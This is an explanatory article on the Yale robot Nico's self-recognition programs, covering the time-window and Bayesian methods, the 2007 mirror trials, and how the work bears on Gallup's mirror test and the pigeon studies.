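# The Yale robot Nico and mirror self-recognition: Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati's experiments

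## The mirror test, the robot Nico and its first method

Nico was an infant-sized humanoid robot at Yale University. Between 2004 and 2009, the computer scientists Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati, with colleagues, programmed it to work out which moving things in its view were parts of itself, including its own arm in a mirror. The programs used little more than a camera and a timer to compare when things moved with when the robot's motors ran. The work drew attention because Nico achieved part of mirror self-recognition, in which an animal or a child treats its reflection as itself, and many psychologists consider that ability a sign of self-awareness.

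### The mark test

The American psychologist Gordon Gallup published the standard test of mirror self-recognition in 1970. Most animals react to a mirror as if they had met another member of their species. Gallup suspected that they might simply lack the practice people get from growing up around mirrors. His subjects were four wild-born chimpanzees at the Delta Regional Primate Research Center, according to the historical article *Simian Selves*. Each spent ten days with a full-length mirror, in a small cage in an otherwise empty room.

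Gallup recalled in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977) that the chimpanzees at first bobbed, vocalized and made threats at the mirror. After two or three days they began to use it on themselves. They groomed parts of their bodies they could not see directly, picked food from between their teeth and blew bubbles at their reflections.

Gallup interpreted this as self-recognition but doubted that his impressions would convince anyone else, so he added a second stage, which researchers now call the mark test or the mirror test. He anesthetized each chimpanzee, removed the mirror, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear with a red dye. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure it had no smell or feel. Once the animals had recovered, he counted how often they touched the marked spots without a mirror, then brought the mirror back. Touches to the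 marks rose more than 25-fold. Some of the chimpanzees also looked at the fingers they had used, or sniffed them.

Gallup also marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and treated the reflection as a stranger, which implies that the first group had learned to recognize themselves during the ten days. Macaques of three species failed the test after as long as three weeks with a mirror. Gallup later gave one crab-eating macaque more than 2,400 hours of exposure over five months, and it failed too. Other researchers have since reported positive results in orangutans, dolphins and elephants.

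The psychologist Beulah Amsterdam adapted the test for children in 1972, replacing the dye with a spot of rouge on the nose. Toward the end of their first year, infants mostly smile and vocalize at the mirror. Some start using it to investigate the spot at around 18 months, and most do so by age two, as Gallup, Anderson and Shillito report in *The Mirror Test* (2002). Nico's body therefore resembled that of a child about a year too young to pass the test.

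### Two explanations of a pass

Gallup reasoned from what the chimpanzee has to infer. Self-awareness, in his usage, is the ability to become the object of one's own attention, and he held that no animal could tell whose reflection it was seeing unless it already had some sense of self. His 1970 report called the result "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form", a phrase that Nautilus quotes in *What Do Animals See in a Mirror?*

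He also tied the self-concept to social life. Early social experience appeared to influence whether a chimpanzee came to recognize itself. An animal with a self-concept can also use its own experience as a guide to what others feel, want and know, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Gallup and colleagues therefore predicted that species that fail the mark test should show no intentional deception, sympathy or grudges.

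Some evidence from children fits the account. In one study of children between 18 and 24 months old, those who recognized themselves in a mirror were more likely to help or comfort a mother who feigned distress. But much else develops in the second year, and two abilities can appear together without either depending on the other. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, gave this as a reason for turning to a robot, because comparisons between species and between ages can hardly settle whether the link is more than a coincidence.

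The psychologist Robert Mitchell defended the rival explanation, notably in a 1997 article. On his account, to recognize itself an animal must understand that images in a mirror correspond to things outside the mirror, and it must be able to match the movement it feels in its body to movement it sees, an ability called kinesthetic-visual matching. The felt movement supplies a rough moving picture of the body's outline, as Boyle explains in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification* (2018). The animal compares this picture with the figure in the mirror, finds that they look alike and move together, and concludes that the figure is its own body. None of these steps requires it to think about its own mind or anyone else's.

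Boyle, a philosopher, sides with Mitchell against Gallup on that point because nothing in the task singles out an animal's psychological properties. But she finds a gap in Mitchell's account. Monkeys can see much of their own bodies and can use mirrors to find hidden food, yet they do not recognize themselves. If kinesthetic-visual matching only provides information about how one looks, it is hard to see why monkeys should need it when their eyes already provide such information. Boyle argues that the animal must also be able to think "that's me", identifying itself with an object in the world, and that this thought is harder than it seems.

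The two camps still disagree. According to the 2025 review *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, the psychologist Alain Morin argued as late as 2022 that the classic experiments, including those on chimpanzees, had not ruled out kinesthetic-visual matching.

Because a robot's programmers know exactly what went into it, experiments with a robot can help show what mirror self-recognition requires in a way that experiments with animals cannot. If a program with no representation of anyone's mind groups the robot's reflection with its arm, then that part of mirror self-recognition does not require social understanding, however chimpanzees and children do it.

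### Nico's body

The Yale Social Robotics Lab built Nico to test theories of how human infants learn from and about other people. It had a head, an upper torso and one arm, with the proportions of a one-year-old. Gold and Scassellati (2005) describe the robot as it was then in *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*. The arm had six degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, the same number as a human arm down to the wrist. The head and neck had seven more. Each eye had two small cameras, one with a wide view and one with a narrow view, to imitate human sight, which is sharp only at the center. The self-recognition experiments used the wide view, and the programmers limited the arm's joint angles to keep it always in the picture.

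The vision software looked for change. It subtracted each camera image from the one before and kept the pixels whose brightness had changed by more than a set amount:

I_raw = T(|I₀ − I₁|)

Here I₀ is the current image, I₁ is the previous one, and T is the threshold that removes small differences. The software then grouped the remaining pixels into regions and drew a box around each one. It matched boxes of similar shape and position from one image to the next, so that an object kept the same identity for as long as it moved. The software had no information about what an arm looks like.

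### The time-window method

The lab's first method, used from 2004 to 2006, relied on temporal contingency, a dependable relation in time between an action and what follows it. When the robot acts and something in view responds, the delay helps identify what responded. The robot's own arm moves almost at once, a ball it has dropped keeps moving after the arm stops, and a person reacting to the robot takes longer still. People also use such delays without noticing. The psychologist Albert Michotte showed viewers a film of one circle rolling up to another, and whether they saw the second circle as moving by itself depended on the pause before it rolled away.

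The program learned the delay that belonged to the robot's own arm and then used it as a test:

1. The robot, on its own, makes a random arm movement. A clock starts from zero as the motor command goes out.
2. The vision software waits for a new moving region. The clock reading when the region first appears is the delay, t₁.
3. The robot repeats this many times. The shortest and longest delays become the two ends of a window, from t₁min to t₁max.
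4. From then on, whenever a moving region first appears inside the window after a motor command, the program labels it "self".

The raw delays were too unreliable to use directly. Flicker in the camera image could register as motion too early, and a slight turn of the wrist could go undetected until late. By 2005 the program therefore kept only the middle 95 percent of the delays. About one in twenty of the robot's own movements should then fall outside this window, but without the cut, a few bad measurements would stretch the window until it included almost anything that moved.

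Earlier robots had found their own hands by simpler means. At MIT, Paul Fitzpatrick had programmed a robot to wave its hand before each trial and treat whatever moved as its hand, which was enough because the research was not about self-recognition. Other systems were designed on the assumption that nothing else in the scene would move. Gold and Scassellati wanted a method that would work with other moving things in view and that did not start from a kinematic model, which describes the arm's joints and how they move.

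Leaving out a model of the joints also made a mirror easy to handle. A reflected arm appears where no such model would put it, but it starts to move at the same moment as the real arm, and the program compared only starting times. Nico's method was therefore much simpler than the matching Mitchell described, in which an animal compares the shape and course of a movement it sees with what it feels.

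### What the method could recognize

The window widened as the robot collected examples, then hardly changed after about 20 movements, or two minutes of practice. When the researchers placed a mirror in front of Nico, the program labeled the moving reflection as self. Gold and Scassellati wrote that Nico could recognize its reflected motion as easily as it could find its real hand, but they did not report how many mirror trials they ran.

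The delay between a motor command and visible motion averaged around 600 milliseconds and varied over a range of almost 400 milliseconds. Much of this variation came from the vision software, which mostly detected motion at the edges of the arm, where successive images differ the most. When the black arm passed in front of a dark shadow, the software could miss part of its motion.

The program also applied the "self" label only to what was moving at that moment. It did not label the robot's head and torso while they were still, or the arm at rest, so Gold and Scassellati stated that Nico could not yet pass the mark test. They proposed having the program learn the arm's color from the regions it had labeled as self and then extend the label to parts that were not moving.

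### People who move with the robot

Other things can start moving within a window of almost 400 milliseconds. In one test reported in 2005, a volunteer shook her hand in front of Nico as soon as she saw the robot move. The program labeled some part of her hand as self in 15 of 44 trials, or 34 percent. Gold and Scassellati called this moderate performance under strenuous conditions, which seems fair, since few people in an ordinary room would try to move as soon as the robot did.

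Gold and Scassellati blamed much of the error on noisy motion data. They thought the method would be far more reliable if the program had an underlying model of objects to which it could attach the separate patches of motion. They also planned to have the program learn a second window, for people. A person responding to the robot moves later than the robot's own arm does, and the typical range of delays might let the program pick out who in the room was engaging with the robot. Because people do not gesture reliably when they interact, the researchers considered vocal signals instead, modeled on an infant's crying.

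A single label of "self" was weak evidence when someone was trying to fool the robot, but several in a row would be much stronger. Suppose the program labels 95 percent of the arm's movements as self, as the trimmed window would suggest, and 34 percent of an imitator's, and that each movement is independent of the last. The arm would then be labeled self five times in a row about 77 percent of the time, and the imitator about once in 220 attempts. But the time-window method judged each movement separately. In 2007 Gold and Scassellati introduced a Bayesian method, which uses each observation to update the probability that an object is the robot. They reported that it was much less prone to error than their earlier method when a person moved at the same time as the robot.

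## How Nico judges whether a moving object is itself

The 2007 program compares three explanations for the motion of each object in view: the robot's own motors produced it, another person or animal produced it, or it is random noise. It updates the probability of each explanation about nine times a second. Each update takes only a few calculations per object, and Scassellati called the method "this dumb simple algorithm" in Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*.

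### From camera images to yes-or-no readings

The wide-angle camera in Nico's right eye supplied about 30 images a second, each 320 by 240 pixels. The vision software began with background subtraction, which removes everything that has stayed in place since the experiment started. This left objects that had moved at some point, along with scattered noise. The software then discarded any connected region of 100 pixels or fewer, about 0.1 percent of the image.

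It then tracked each remaining region by matching it to the region in the previous frame that shared the most pixels with it. When a region split in two, the larger part kept the original identity and the smaller part became a new object.

The software decided whether an object was moving by counting how many of its pixels had changed their region label since the previous frame. An object with an area of A pixels counted as moving if 4√A of them had changed, which is the perimeter of a square with the same area. A region of 2,500 pixels, for example, needed 200 changed pixels. Gold and Scassellati tied the threshold to the perimeter because background subtraction tends to leave fuzzy borders that change constantly.

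The result was one yes-or-no reading per object, moving or not moving, at roughly nine frames a second. The program had a matching reading for the robot itself. Optical encoders, sensors that measure how far a motor has turned, showed whether the arm's motors were running. The arm swept to a random position about every five seconds, and each sweep took about one second. A typical cycle therefore had nine frames of movement followed by 36 frames of rest. The program did not use the direction, speed or shape of the movement.

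With background subtraction, an arm that had moved once stayed visible as a region even when it came to rest, so the program could go on treating it as self. Stoytchev (2011) pointed out in *Self-detection in robots* that the time-window method could not do this. But the software never detected parts of the robot that had not moved since the start, so Nico classified only its arm and not its whole body. Gold and Scassellati noted that software that grouped pixels by their distance from the camera would join the arm to the body, and that the program could then classify both from the arm's movement, but they did not build this.

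### Three models of an object's motion

For every object, the program calculates three likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability that a given model assigns to what the program has observed.

The inanimate model has one parameter, P(r), the probability that random motion appears in any given frame. It covers camera noise and objects that someone drops. The model treats each frame as independent of the others, so if an object moves in k of n frames, its likelihood is

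L_inanimate = P(r)ᵏ × (1 − P(r))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The self model also takes the robot's motors into account. It has two parameters: P(motion | motors on), the probability of seeing the object move while the motors are running, and P(motion | motors off), the probability of seeing it move while they are not. In each frame, the program looks up the probability of what it saw, given what the motors were doing, and multiplies the results together:

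L_self = ∏ₜ P(Mₜ | Φₜ)

Here Mₜ is the motion reading in frame t, Φₜ is the motor reading, and ∏ means the product over all frames. The program never calculates how probable the motor activity itself was, so an irregular series of arm movements does not count against the self model as long as the object moves when the arm does.

The animate-other model is a copy of the self model with the motor readings removed. In this model a person, like the robot, is either active or at rest, and activity makes visible motion more likely. But the robot has no sensor for a person's muscles, so the program has to infer from the motion whether the person is active. This makes it a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between states that an observer cannot see, and each state makes some observations more likely than others. The model needs two more parameters, the probability of starting to move in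 a given frame and the probability of stopping.

A person could have been active in any combination of frames, and the number of combinations doubles with every frame. The program avoids listing them by using the forward algorithm, a standard method that keeps only two running totals. One covers every possible history that ends with the person active, and the other covers every history that ends with the person at rest:

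active(t+1) = P(Mₜ₊₁ | motors on) × [active(t) × (1 − stop) + rest(t) × start]

rest(t+1) = P(Mₜ₊₁ | motors off) × [active(t) × stop + rest(t) × (1 − start)]

L_other = active + rest

Both totals begin at 0.5 because the program has no information about what the person was doing before. The hidden state is a single yes or no about physical activity, so the model does not represent what a person sees, wants or believes. This matters for the dispute between Gallup and Mitchell.

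The formulas suggest that the robot needs the third model, the animate-other model, even if it is only looking for itself. A person who waves without pause moves in every frame, including those when the robot's motors are off. The self model gives motion with the motors off a low probability, but the inanimate model gives it an even lower one, so with only those two models the program would classify the person as self. The animate-other model better explains motion that is frequent but unrelated to the robot's own.

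### From likelihoods to probabilities

A likelihood is not yet the probability that a model is correct. To get that, the program multiplies each likelihood by a prior, the probability it assigns to the model before seeing any evidence. Gold and Scassellati set the priors to 0.8 for inanimate, 0.1 for self and 0.1 for animate other, because they considered noise both simpler and more common than the alternatives. The program then divides each result by the sum of all three, so that the probabilities add up to one. For self, this gives

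P(self) = 0.1 × L_self / (0.8 × L_inanimate + 0.1 × L_self + 0.1 × L_other)

The priors mainly keep Nico from labeling a new object too soon. They stay fixed while the likelihoods keep multiplying, so after enough frames the evidence outweighs them.

### How the program learns its parameters

Gold and Scassellati did not specify which object was the arm. They set P(r), P(motion | motors on) and P(motion | motors off) all to 0.5, which they called an implausible value, and the program corrected them from its observations. Each starting value counted as much as 30 observations, or about three seconds of data, so that the first few frames could not change it too much.

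The program learns by counting. To estimate P(motion | motors on), it would ideally take all the frames in which the motors were running and find the share in which the arm moved. Since it does not know for certain which object is the arm, it counts every object, but weights each observation by its current probability that the object is self:

P(motion | motors on) = Σ P(self) × M × Φ / Σ P(self) × Φ

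In this formula, M and Φ are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and Σ sums over all objects and frames. The program estimates P(motion | motors off) in the same way from the frames with the motors off. It estimates P(r) from all frames, weighted by the probability that the object is inanimate.

This is a form of expectation maximization, a method that alternates between classifying the data with a model and fitting the model to the classified data. The usual version reprocesses all the earlier observations each time. Nico's program updates its estimates as each frame arrives, without revising its earlier classifications. Gold and Scassellati say this loses little accuracy.

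The method works even though the three starting values are equal. At first the self and inanimate models give every observation the same probability, so the evidence cannot distinguish them. But the arm moves more often when the motors are on, and the weighted counts soon reflect this. The self model then fits the arm better than it fits other objects, and the arm's frames begin to get more weight. Gold and Scassellati wrote that they had expected the program to need an initial hint that motion was more likely when the motors were running.

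After four minutes the program consistently arrived at about 0.020 for P(r), 0.73 for P(motion | motors on) and 0.11 for P(motion | motors off). These values give the following probabilities for a single frame:

| What the program observes | Self model | Inanimate model |
|---|---|---|
| Motors on, object moving | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Motors on, object still | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Motors off, object moving | 0.11 | 0.02 |
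| Motors off, object still | 0.89 | 0.98 |

With perfect sensors, the self model would have learned values close to 1 and 0 instead of 0.73 and 0.11. The difference probably comes from the short delay before the motors reach a visible speed, and from times when the software lost track of the arm or the arm moved out of view.

The table also shows that the program learns much more from motion than from stillness. A frame of motion while the motors are running favors self over inanimate by 0.73 to 0.02, or about 36 to 1, which is more than enough to overcome the priors' 8 to 1 advantage for inanimate. A frame of rest favors inanimate by only 0.98 to 0.89, so it takes all 36 resting frames in a cycle to cancel one frame of matching motion.

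The animate-other model takes its parameters from the robot rather than learning them by watching people. Estimating the parameters of a hidden Markov model normally requires repeated passes over all the data, which would have been too slow for a robot working in real time. Gold and Scassellati instead copied P(motion | motors on) and P(motion | motors off) from the self model, assuming that the robot was about as likely to notice a person's movement as its own. The program took the start and stop probabilities from the robot's own motor activity. People do not move in one-second sweeps, but they tend to keep moving once they have started, and Gold and Scassellati argued that the model needed to capture little more than this. The program distinguishes self from other by whether the motion matches the robot's motor activity.

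### A worked example

Suppose a new object appears and moves in nine frames in a row, exactly while the robot's motors are running for one full sweep of the arm. The probability of this motion under the self model is 0.73⁹, or about 0.059. Under the inanimate model it is 0.02⁹, or about 5 in 10¹⁶, which rules that model out.

The animate-other model also needs start and stop probabilities, which Gold and Scassellati did not report. The figures below assume 1/36 for starting and 1/9 for stopping, which fit one second of movement in every five. In the first frame, the chance that the person is active is 0.5 × 8/9 + 0.5 × 1/36, or 0.458. Multiplying by 0.73 gives an active total of 0.335. The rest total is 0.542 × 0.11, or 0.060. Repeating the step for all nine frames gives a likelihood of about 0.011.

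The evidence therefore favors self over animate other by only about 5 to 1. Including the priors, the program would give self a probability of 84 percent and animate other 16 percent. The margin is small because the program started with an even chance that the person was already moving, and a person who is already moving will probably continue.

The result is much clearer if the object was at rest just before the motors started. The person would then have had to begin moving at the right moment (probability 1/36) and continue for eight more frames (probability (8/9)⁸, or 0.39). Multiplying these by 0.059 gives about 0.0006. Histories in which the person starts later or stops early bring the total to about 0.0008, so self is now favored by about 75 to 1.

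The resting frames also add evidence for self, because the object stays still when the motors are off. Over a full cycle of nine moving and 36 resting frames, self becomes about 850 times more likely relative to animate other. The self model has the advantage because it uses the motor readings to predict when motion should start and stop, while the animate-other model treats those starts and stops as chance events.

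### What else would count as self

These formulas imply several limits, although these are inferences and not the results of trials. Most generally, the robot would classify anything that moves exactly when its motors run as itself. That includes its reflection, but also a stick in its hand or a person moving to the same beat. The program also could not distinguish the robot from a second one running on the same commands, because both would produce the same readings.

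Delay weakens the evidence that a moving object is the robot itself. If the image lags one frame behind the motors, each sweep begins with a frame in which the motors are on but the image is still, and ends with one in which the motors are off but the image is moving. Together, these mismatches reduce the self likelihood by a factor of (0.73 × 0.89) / (0.27 × 0.11), or about 22. The animate-other likelihood stays the same because it does not depend on the robot's motors. With the values in the worked example, a lag of one frame would cut the advantage of self from 850 to 1 to about 39 to 1. A lag of two frames would leave the models nearly even. At three frames, a third of a second, animate other would be favored by about 12 to 1.

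A mirror adds no delay between Nico's movement and its image, but a slow video screen could. The Bayesian method has no parameter for delay. It compares what the motors and the object are doing in the same frame, so it can tolerate only as much lag as its learned probabilities allow. Gold and Scassellati's earlier method, which used a learned time window, handled delay better.

The same sensitivity helps Nico distinguish itself from imitators, since a reaction time of a quarter of a second is more than two frames. This fits Stoytchev's description of a 2009 follow-up with the same three models as "not confused when a person tried to mimic the actions of the robot". Someone who learned the robot's rhythm and anticipated its movements would be harder to exclude.

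Stoytchev objected that methods like this one detect probabilistic relationships, while identifying oneself requires detecting a causal one. His own program measures how often an object moves after a motor command and how often the object's movements follow a command. An object must score above 0.75 on both to count as self. In one of his tests, a video effect added a second robot that copied the first 0.66 seconds late, and the program correctly classified it as other. But Nico's self model also penalizes both commands without movement and movement without commands, as the table of probabilities shows, and a second robot that moved with no delay would also pass Stoytchev's test. Both methods measure how closely movements and motor commands match in time, and neither can establish that the commands caused the movements.

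Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, thought the Bayesian approach would be hard to use in realistic settings because it needed yes-or-no readings for both action and perception, and software that could pick out the body continuously and reliably. The need for reliable tracking is a weakness, because whenever Nico's software lost the arm and found it again, the program treated it as a new object and had to classify it from scratch, although it usually did so quickly.

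Gold and Scassellati chose simple yes-or-no readings, but pointed out that the product formula for the self model would work equally well if Mₜ were a full set of joint angles and Φₜ a path through space. This richer version could distinguish objects that move at the same time but in different ways, and might also let the robot recognize what another person was doing.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) use more detailed readings in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*. Their program compares a humanoid robot's 29 joint angles and the direction it faces with the outline of each body in view. In simulated scenes with two identical robots in different poses, it matched the readings to the right robot in 99.5 percent of frames. Timing alone could not distinguish the robots if both moved at once. But the program is designed to ignore where a body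 stands and how large it appears, so it should be unable to distinguish two robots in the same pose facing the same way.

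## The 2007 experiment and what it shows about the mirror test

Gold and Scassellati tested the three-model program in 20 trials. In each trial the program learned from scratch, then classified the robot's reflection, and finally classified a person.

### The 20 trials

In the learning phase, Nico watched its own arm for four minutes with no mirror present. The view also included students passing in the hall next to the lab and some light fixtures that the vision software had failed to filter out. To avoid labeling every frame by hand, the researchers recorded the program's probabilities for the largest object in view, which was usually the arm.

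The researchers froze the learned values at the four-minute mark, so the later tests depended only on what the program had learned without a mirror. They then placed a mirror in front of Nico and, as the arm continued its random sweeps, recorded the probabilities for the largest object in the mirror area. In the final phase, the program observed Gold for two minutes while the arm kept moving every five seconds. Gold sat and checked his watch, drank bottled water, and juggled, without knowing how the program was classifying him. The juggling tested the case in which the animate-other model matters most, when a person moves whether or not the robot does.

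The program classified the reflection as self and Gold as animate other in all 20 trials. It could classify the reflection after one complete sweep of the arm, and it classified Gold about as quickly. Its confidence that the reflection was self stayed high, apart from small dips at regular intervals. Gold and Scassellati thought the dips probably came from the motors, which took a moment to reach a speed that the camera could detect.

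A perfect score in 20 trials is good evidence that the method worked in this setting, but 20 trials are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. A method that failed one time in ten would still get a perfect score in about 12 percent of such experiments. All the trials also used the same robot and the same person, who had helped design the program.

### People who copy the robot

The 2007 paper reports no trial in which a person deliberately copied Nico. It therefore has no figure to compare with the older time-window method's 34 percent error rate against an imitator, although it claims that the Bayesian method copes better with simultaneous movement.

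Gold and Scassellati followed up with *Using probabilistic reasoning over time to self-recognize*, published in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* in 2009. According to Stoytchev, a mimic did not confuse the method in this follow-up.

Lanillos and colleagues later tried the same thing with their own program on a different robot. The program correctly classified an experimenter who was trying to make the same movements as the robot, although they expected that perfect synchronization would fool it. They pointed out that people make a similar mistake when they see an arm move exactly in step with their own commands and feel that they are moving it.

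### The argument about social understanding

Gold and Scassellati's program put the robot's reflection in the same category as the robot's arm without any information about what anyone else sees, thinks or feels. This one example is enough to establish their main conclusion, that social understanding is not necessary for this kind of recognition.

Gold and Scassellati then suggested, more broadly, that the mirror test might measure only how well an organism adapts to new kinds of visual feedback, and might have nothing to do with self-awareness or theory of mind. The robot alone cannot establish this about animals, because chimpanzees might use social understanding to solve a problem that a machine can solve without it.

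Scassellati made this distinction in an interview with Yale Alumni Magazine. When something works on the robot, he said, "it never means that it works the same way on children". He compared himself to an ornithologist who builds an airplane. The airplane will not fully explain birds, but building it can reveal the forces that birds must deal with.

The student newspaper Yale Daily News was less careful, reporting that Nico's success suggests that chimpanzees "may just be tracking motion as well". In the same article, Gold said that even if chimpanzees rely on motion, it is unclear whether they use its presence or absence, or some other quality of the motion. He also complained that many people overstate what robots' programs can do.

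The experiment bears on Gallup's theory less directly than the 2007 paper implies. Gold and Scassellati present the theory as the view that an animal must have some idea of how it appears to others. But Gallup began with a sense of self and treated insight into other minds as a result of it. A robot that recognizes itself without understanding others would therefore mainly challenge his prediction that the two abilities go together. To refute his central claim, the robot would have to recognize itself without any sense of self.

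Whether Nico recognizes itself depends on what counts as recognition. Scassellati told the magazine that self-awareness generally implies an ability to think and reflect about oneself, which Nico does not have. He took the result as a sign that "maybe we shouldn't be thinking of this as a high-level, complex thing". A defender of Gallup could reply that Nico does not recognize itself in the relevant sense either. The program would work the same way if its programmers had named the category "type 2" instead of "self". Boyle's requirement that an animal be able to think "that's me" leads to the same objection.

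### What Nico would still need for the mark test

Gold and Scassellati acknowledged that Nico had not gone through a complete mirror test, because the program only sorted the real arm and the reflected arm into one category. To pass, a subject has to learn what it normally looks like so that it can notice a new mark. It also has to work out where the mark seen in the mirror is on its own body, so that it can reach for that spot.

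People also understand that a mirror image is an illusion or a representation of themselves. Gold and Scassellati thought this was probably the hardest part of human understanding to reproduce. They added that nobody knows how far any other species understands it, so a chimpanzee might pass the mark test without understanding this.

Gold and Scassellati did not expect the other two steps to be very difficult. A program could learn the robot's appearance by applying machine learning to the parts of the image it had already labeled as self. They argued that finding the marked place on the body could not be very demanding, since even pigeons had learned to do it. *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) later broke the mark test down into the components a robot would need.

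### The trained pigeons

The pigeon study was the work of Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner at Harvard. Skinner was a leading behaviorist, who held that psychologists should explain behavior without appealing to a mind. As Epstein (1981), in *On Pigeons and People*, explains, the researchers first taught the birds two separate skills, which took 10 to 15 hours over 10 days:

1. Without a mirror, each pigeon received food for pecking blue stick-on dots on its own body. The researchers placed the dots, one at a time, on almost every part that the bird could see.
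2. With a mirror, the pigeon received food for turning around and pecking the place on the chamber wall where a blue dot had briefly flashed. It never had a dot on its body during this training.

For the test, the researchers put a blue dot on each pigeon's breast and a white bib around its neck. The bib covered the dot whenever the bird lowered its head to look. With the mirror covered, none of the three pigeons pecked at the dot. Within seconds after the researchers uncovered the mirror, the birds began to move their heads repeatedly toward the part of the bib that hid the dot. One bird continued for more than six minutes, although it received no food.

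Epstein thought the result might mean that the mark test is a poor measure of self-concept, or even that pigeons have a self-concept too. But he concluded that "self-concept" is not a useful scientific category, because it distracts researchers from the experiences that produce the behavior. He assumed that Gallup's chimpanzees had acquired both skills before their test.

Gallup objected that the pigeons had not spontaneously used the mirror to explore their bodies, as his chimpanzees had before he marked them. Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?* (2014) compares the birds to a student who memorizes the answers to a multiple-choice exam. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the study "one of the greatest travesties in behavioral science".

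The result was also in doubt for years. The 2008 study *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* notes that another team had failed to replicate it and had found that pigeons directed less behavior at themselves when a mirror was present. But Uchino and Watanabe replicated it with two pigeons in *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited* (2014). They trained both skills extensively, rewarding pecks with food each time, and the birds combined the skills on their own when tested.

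The replication strengthens one part of Gold and Scassellati's reply. An animal that does not normally recognize itself can learn within days to use a mirror to find a spot on its body. But the pigeons had learned to peck blue dots wherever they found them, so they did not need to know what they usually looked like or notice that anything had changed. The study therefore does not support the claim that learning one's appearance is easy.

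Gallup's complaint about spontaneity applies less to Nico than to the pigeons in one respect, because the program had no practice with mirrors before it classified the reflection. Its values came entirely from the unreflected arm. But Gold and Scassellati had given it the category "self" in advance, along with the rule for deciding what belonged there.

Research on pigeons also gives a reason to doubt that Nico was close to passing the mirror test. *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons* (Wittek, Matsui and colleagues, 2021) proposes that mirror self-recognition involves at least two independent abilities: detecting that another figure moves in synchrony with oneself, and understanding that the figure is oneself. It reports that pigeons can do the first but not the second. Nico's program also detects synchrony. If Wittek and colleagues are right, a robot that also learned its own appearance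 and could locate the mark might touch the right spot without having the understanding that Gallup's test was meant to reveal.

### Four minutes and two years

Nico needed four minutes to learn its self model, while children take nearly two years to recognize themselves and adult chimpanzees usually need a few days with a mirror. Gold and Scassellati accepted that their model did not fit the times for children and chimpanzees.

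Gold and Scassellati suggested that animals learn a more complicated relation between their motor activity and what they see, which takes longer to learn because it has more parameters. A richer model might also predict where the body should appear, and a mirror would violate that prediction by showing the arm in the wrong place. The animal would then need a model that predicts positions in detail but still allows for its own motion appearing somewhere unexpected. Some species might fail the mirror test because they mature too quickly to learn such a model.

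This is a plausible explanation, but it weakens the comparison between Nico and animals. Nico accepts a reflection easily because it has no expectations about position. If animals do have such expectations, they must learn to overcome them, a step Nico's method skips.

Timing may not be why children take two years to pass the mark test. Stoytchev describes a filter that is sensitive to the exact delay between a motor command and its sensory result, and considers it important in starting human development. If infants have such a filter from early on, something else must explain why they pass the test so much later.

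Gold and Scassellati also saw a possible link to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both to an animal's own actions and to the same actions by others. Nico's program likewise uses one model for both. But monkeys have mirror neurons and still fail the mirror test, so Gold and Scassellati thought the cells might be necessary but not sufficient for passing it, or that apes might have a more sophisticated version.

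### Does the same result mean the same mechanism?

Gallup later responded to this kind of research. In *Mirror self-recognition*, Anderson and Gallup (2015) reviewed attempts to produce self-recognition in primates, including by training monkeys to pass the mark test. They found no compelling evidence that monkeys or gibbons recognize themselves. In a passage that Lanillos and colleagues quote, they added that training or programming can reproduce some features of self-recognition without reproducing the mechanisms behind it, or anything like them.

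Lanillos and colleagues present this as a criticism of three robot projects: the 2009 article on Nico, Stoytchev's experiments and their own earlier work. Anderson and Gallup cannot have meant all three, because that earlier work did not appear until 2016. Of the three, they cite only the Nico article.

Epstein had raised a similar problem in 1981, when he argued against computer models of human thought. Many different programs can do the same job, so a program that reproduces a behavior does not show how people produce it. He considered pigeons a better model because their anatomy and evolutionary history are much closer to ours. Anderson and Gallup's objection applies to trained animals as well as robots.

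The objection limits how much Nico can support Mitchell's theory that animals rely on kinesthetic-visual matching. Nico makes the theory more credible by showing that even a very simple form of matching works on a real machine with noisy images, but it provides no evidence that animals do the same. Gold and Scassellati wrote only that their results "would tend to lend support" to Mitchell's arguments. The objection does not affect the claim that a system can classify its reflection as self without social understanding, which would be true even if no animal used Nico's method.

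Lanillos and colleagues largely accepted the criticism. They agreed that it is debatable whether robots recognize themselves the way chimpanzees do, and they limited their claims to the matching of movement and sensation. They still thought it possible to pass part of the mirror test without being self-conscious.

### Recognition without an inference

Researchers have to study people and animals to find out which mechanism they use. In *Mental vs. Embodied Models of Mirrored Self-Recognition*, the philosopher Schwenkler draws on such evidence to question the common assumption that recognizing oneself takes a chain of reasoning, such as "Mirrors usually show what is in front of them; I am in front of this mirror; so the figure in it is probably me."

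Schwenkler doubts that children reason this way, because they do not acquire the ability all at once. In a study that tested the same children repeatedly, some recognized themselves one week and then failed for several weeks. Others failed the mark test but looked embarrassed by their altered reflection. A person usually either makes an inference or doesn't, so this pattern looks more like learning a skill, such as hitting a ball.

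His other evidence comes from the "mirror sign", a delusion in which people with brain damage take their reflection for someone else. One patient, FE, correctly identified the examiner's reflection but thought his own was a stranger in his house. FE clearly knew how mirrors work, and explanations do not cure such patients. Schwenkler therefore doubts that the problem is a mistake in reasoning.

He proposes instead that seeing oneself in a mirror has a distinctive sensorimotor profile, a pattern in how the image changes as one moves. An animal could learn to respond to this pattern just as it reacts to something pressing on its back, without reasoning about what the feeling means. It would not need to be aware that it was looking at itself.

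FE's case is also hard to explain by movement alone. His reflection moved whenever he did, and he remarked that the stranger "moves about freely with us", but he did not recognize himself. Researchers found that his ability to recognize his own face in a mirror was severely impaired. This suggests that appearance matters to people as well as movement, although a delusion caused by brain damage may reveal little about how children first learn to recognize themselves.

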